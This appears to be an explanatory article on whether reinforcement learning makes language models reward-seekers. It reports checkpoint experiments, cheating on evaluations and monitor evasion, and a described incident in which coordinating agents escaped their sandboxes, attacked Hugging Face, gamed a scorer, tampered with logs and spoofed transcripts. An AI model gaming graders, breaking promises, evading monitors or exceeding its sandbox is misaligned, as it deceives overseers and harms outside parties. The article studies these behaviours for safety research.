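Each measurement needs two copies of a checkpoint. One copy learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learns the reverse. Both copies then write code, and the researchers compare how often each uses comprehensions:

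gap = logit R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − logit R(users prefer f, grader prefers the alternative)

Here f is the feature, R is the share of programs that contain it, and logit R is ln(R / (1 − R)). The logarithm keeps the gap from shrinking when R is near 0% or 100%. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference.

The documents include an opposing authority because, when they described only one authority in early trials, models guessed what the others would want. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and used comprehensions.

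Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please one of three authorities: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users still favoured the grader slightly on three of four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training and note that the unmodified model already favoured the grader. Whatever the cause, the change in the gap between checkpoints is more trustworthy than the size of the gap at any one checkpoint.

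The o3 experiment used three neutral features of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Testing each of the six pairs of authorities in both directions with each feature required 36 trained copies of every checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority it was paired with. The gaps among the other three authorities changed much less.

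The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise to a supervisor. It was smaller and less certain on a moral dilemma task and on a set of agentic programming exercises. Those exercises are closer to ordinary programming work than the dilemma or promise tasks, so it is unclear how widely the trend holds.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In the promise task, the model has to promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then cannot finish the job without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

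| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards only finished tasks hardly changed the late checkpoint's behavior, but learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep most of its promises. A model would behave this way if it had already assumed that its score depended on finishing the task. The change in belief also affected the late checkpoint much more than the early one on a second task, which required falsifying reports to succeed.

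Reading the models' reasoning would have been a poor substitute, because the early and late checkpoints both reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts on the researchers' reward-seeking tests.

### What the checkpoint comparison supports

The two copies of each checkpoint differ only in the content of their documents, so any difference in their behavior must come from the documents. Unlike separate releases, the checkpoints differ mainly in the amount of RL. Together, these comparisons are good evidence that more RL made this model's behavior depend more on its beliefs about the grader.

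Later checkpoints may instead have learned the documents better, or recalled more of them because they reasoned for longer. The small changes among the other authorities are only partial evidence against this, because better learning would widen a model's existing slight lean towards the grader but would not create a gap between users and leadership if the model weighed them equally. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and several others separately, and found that none accounted for the rise.

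The result also comes from one run at one company. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with OLMo 3, using checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. RL on checkable tasks therefore does not always produce measurable reward-seeking. OLMo 3 may have had too little RL of the relevant kind, or may have learned too little about how developers train models to represent a grader usefully.

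Højmark and colleagues found a clearer effect in models that other researchers had deliberately trained to reward-hack. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the reward-hacking version by 86. In Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15, so similar training can have very different effects on different models.

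These results don't establish how finished models behave, since the public never used the o3 checkpoints and developers add safety training before release. That training might replace the pursuit of scores with real honesty. Or it might only teach the model that graders reward honesty, and the model could then stop being honest when it expects a different grader or none. In either case, the model would score well on an ordinary honesty test. Repeating the experiment on a finished model would help distinguish the two, but the evaluator would need to train copies of the model, which ordinary paid access may not allow.

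### Which traits spread during training

Evaluators would also like to know in advance which kinds of RL produce reward-seeking. Apollo Research now puts this kind of question ahead of testing current models. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that such tests cannot show what the next generation will do.

In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait, such as a habit of cheating or of checking one's work, more or less common. Researchers have mostly argued about these pressures in words, and measurements would let them test competing explanations.

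The Price equation, which biologists use to follow a trait under natural selection, offers a simple way to see how such pressures work. If each attempt's weight in the next round is proportional to its reward, then

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

In the median example, the average reward is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.36. The covariance is the average of trait times reward minus the product of their averages, which is 0.10 × 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.36 = 0.054. Dividing 0.054 by 0.36 gives 0.15, so the shortcut's share rises by 15 percentage points, from 10% to 25%.

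*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the Price equation on small language models. The reward depended on the quality of the model's action, and the researchers gave some actions an extra trait that was correlated with quality. Traits with a positive correlation spread, traits with a negative one declined, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait can therefore spread because it tends to accompany good work, even if the reward doesn't depend on it. But a trait that appeared in none of the actions could not spread, however strong its correlation with reward.

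The model's habits before RL therefore matter a great deal. Under the equation, if the median model had never taken the shortcut, the shortcut's share would have stayed at zero. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which a model's starting tendencies shape what RL amplifies.

The framework's most useful prediction for safety is that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. If 10,000 training attempts are divided evenly among ten kinds of task, a model can practise a trick that works on only one kind up to 1,000 times. With 1,000 kinds, it can practise that trick only up to ten times. In both cases, it can practise finding out what the grader checks and satisfying it on all 10,000 attempts.

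An earlier mathematical sketch, *Physics of RL*, reached the same conclusion from explicit assumptions. It divides a model's attempts into those that reason about reward and those that use local skills. Reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective, improves faster, or transfers better between tasks. In simulations, task variety favoured reward-seeking when it was more effective on average and transferred to new tasks at least as well as local skills did. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more variety it needed to take over.

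The sketch acknowledges that some of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as that getting better at a task does nothing to make reward-seeking more effective on it. One reader objected that reasoning about the grader is extra work, so a model that still needs the local skills may gain nothing from it. Another noted that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks and is not reward-seeking. This objection limits what the prediction can show, since varied training should strengthen honest general skills too. Whether reward-seeking or those skills grow faster probably depends on how often the graders reward something other than good work.

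Developers usually try to fix a model that has learned the wrong lesson from narrow training by training it on a wider range of tasks. If the prediction is right, this might strengthen reward-seeking.

### Whether RL makes cheating inevitable

All five models in AISI's cyber tests cheated, but this does not show that RL inevitably leads to frequent cheating. Suppose two models that both went through a lot of RL take the same test, and one cheats in 1% of runs and the other in 60%. That would mean a lot of RL is not enough on its own to make a model cheat often, although RL might still cause much of the cheating that remains. The reason the first model rarely cheated would not be clear from the two rates alone, because releases differ in many ways besides RL.

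Even a 1% cheating rate matters for a model that people use all day. If that rate carried over to real work and runs were independent, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs.

Low cheating rates may partly reflect undetected cheating, or models that recognised the test. AISI treats the rates from its own study of cheating as lower bounds, because the automated monitor it used can miss cases. RL can make this problem worse. Hu and colleagues warn that when a developer penalises the cheats a monitor detects, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. Measured cheating would then fall further than actual cheating.

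They instead propose that when the monitor flags a cheat, training should confine what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes afterwards. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented even some cheats that the monitors had missed, and the models still learned the intended tasks. If this method works at full scale, developers could train models extensively on imperfectly scored tasks while teaching them less cheating.

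### What cheating does to capability scores

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. NIST, the US standards agency, found cases of what it calls solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the real situation. The score may then overstate what the agent can do.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50 honestly, fails 30, and passes the other 20 by cheating. The evaluator can report any of three scores:

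| Treatment of the 20 cheats | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 70% |
| Count them as failures | 50% |
| Leave those tasks out | 50 / 80 = 62.5% |

Without cheating, the model might have solved all 20 of those tasks or none of them, so its score would have been between 50% and 70%. If a safety policy sets its threshold at 60%, whether the model crosses it depends on whether evaluators count the cheats as successes or failures. Counting them as failures gives the lower score, so it is the more lenient choice when the aim is to rule out danger, even though it looks strict.

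The range widens as cheating becomes more common. Højmark and colleagues note that METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. A suite of long tasks like METR's is especially vulnerable to cheating, because a few cheats on the longest tasks can change the whole estimate.

Cheating can also distort comparisons that vary RL or inference compute. If a model solves 50% of tasks without cheating throughout an RL run, while the share it passes only by cheating rises from 0% to 20%, its capability will appear to rise from 50% to 70%. A larger token budget gives a model more time to look for a flaw in the scoring, so cheating could also explain part of the improvement measured at larger budgets. Evaluators need to check for cheating at every checkpoint and every budget, since checking at only one point would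 miss changes in how often it happens.

In tests of hacking skill, discarding every run in which the model cheated can hide the capability the evaluator is looking for. A model that gets past the test's own security may have shown more skill than the task required. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if models cheat no more often, because more capable models could find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect.

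### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR and Redwood Research then investigated at OpenAI's offices and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

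About 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone in a separate sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

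This is what reward-seeking might look like in capable agents, since they put their effort into the scorer rather than the tasks. But the investigators inferred the motive afterwards from the agents' behaviour and reasoning. They had no early and late checkpoints to compare, so the incident is much weaker evidence for RL as the cause than the o3 experiment is.

The incident more directly undermines evaluators' usual assumption that repeated runs of a model are independent, like coin tosses. Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 0.1% chance of discovering a cheat. On average, 1.2 agents will find it, and the overall score will hardly change. If the agents share a message board, one agent's discovery lets all of them use the cheat. The chance that at least one agent finds it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and every score after that discovery could be worthless.

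Even modest sharing leaves an evaluator with far less information than the number of runs suggests. If n runs have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent runs. With 1,200 runs and a correlation of 0.05, that is about 20. A confidence interval that assumes 1,200 independent runs would be nearly eight times too narrow.

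Communication between agents also changes what the evaluator is testing. If hundreds of agents can build on one another's work, a token budget for each agent no longer limits the effort behind a result. A success on a test meant for individual agents might then show what a large team can do. The evaluator could overstate the skill of one agent and would have only a poorly controlled measurement of the team.

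About 500 agents, however, stayed out of the attack, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes an agent that judged another agent's activity malicious and refused to take part. A behavioural test should therefore record what each agent did as well as what the group achieved.

Separating the agents' contributions requires reliable records, and these were compromised too. Noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, meaning they falsely described what the agent had done. Evaluators often read transcripts to rule out cheating, but this doesn't work if agents can falsify them. Evaluators need activity logs that agents cannot alter, and must test the barriers between sandboxes before treating 1,200 runs as 1,200 separate results.
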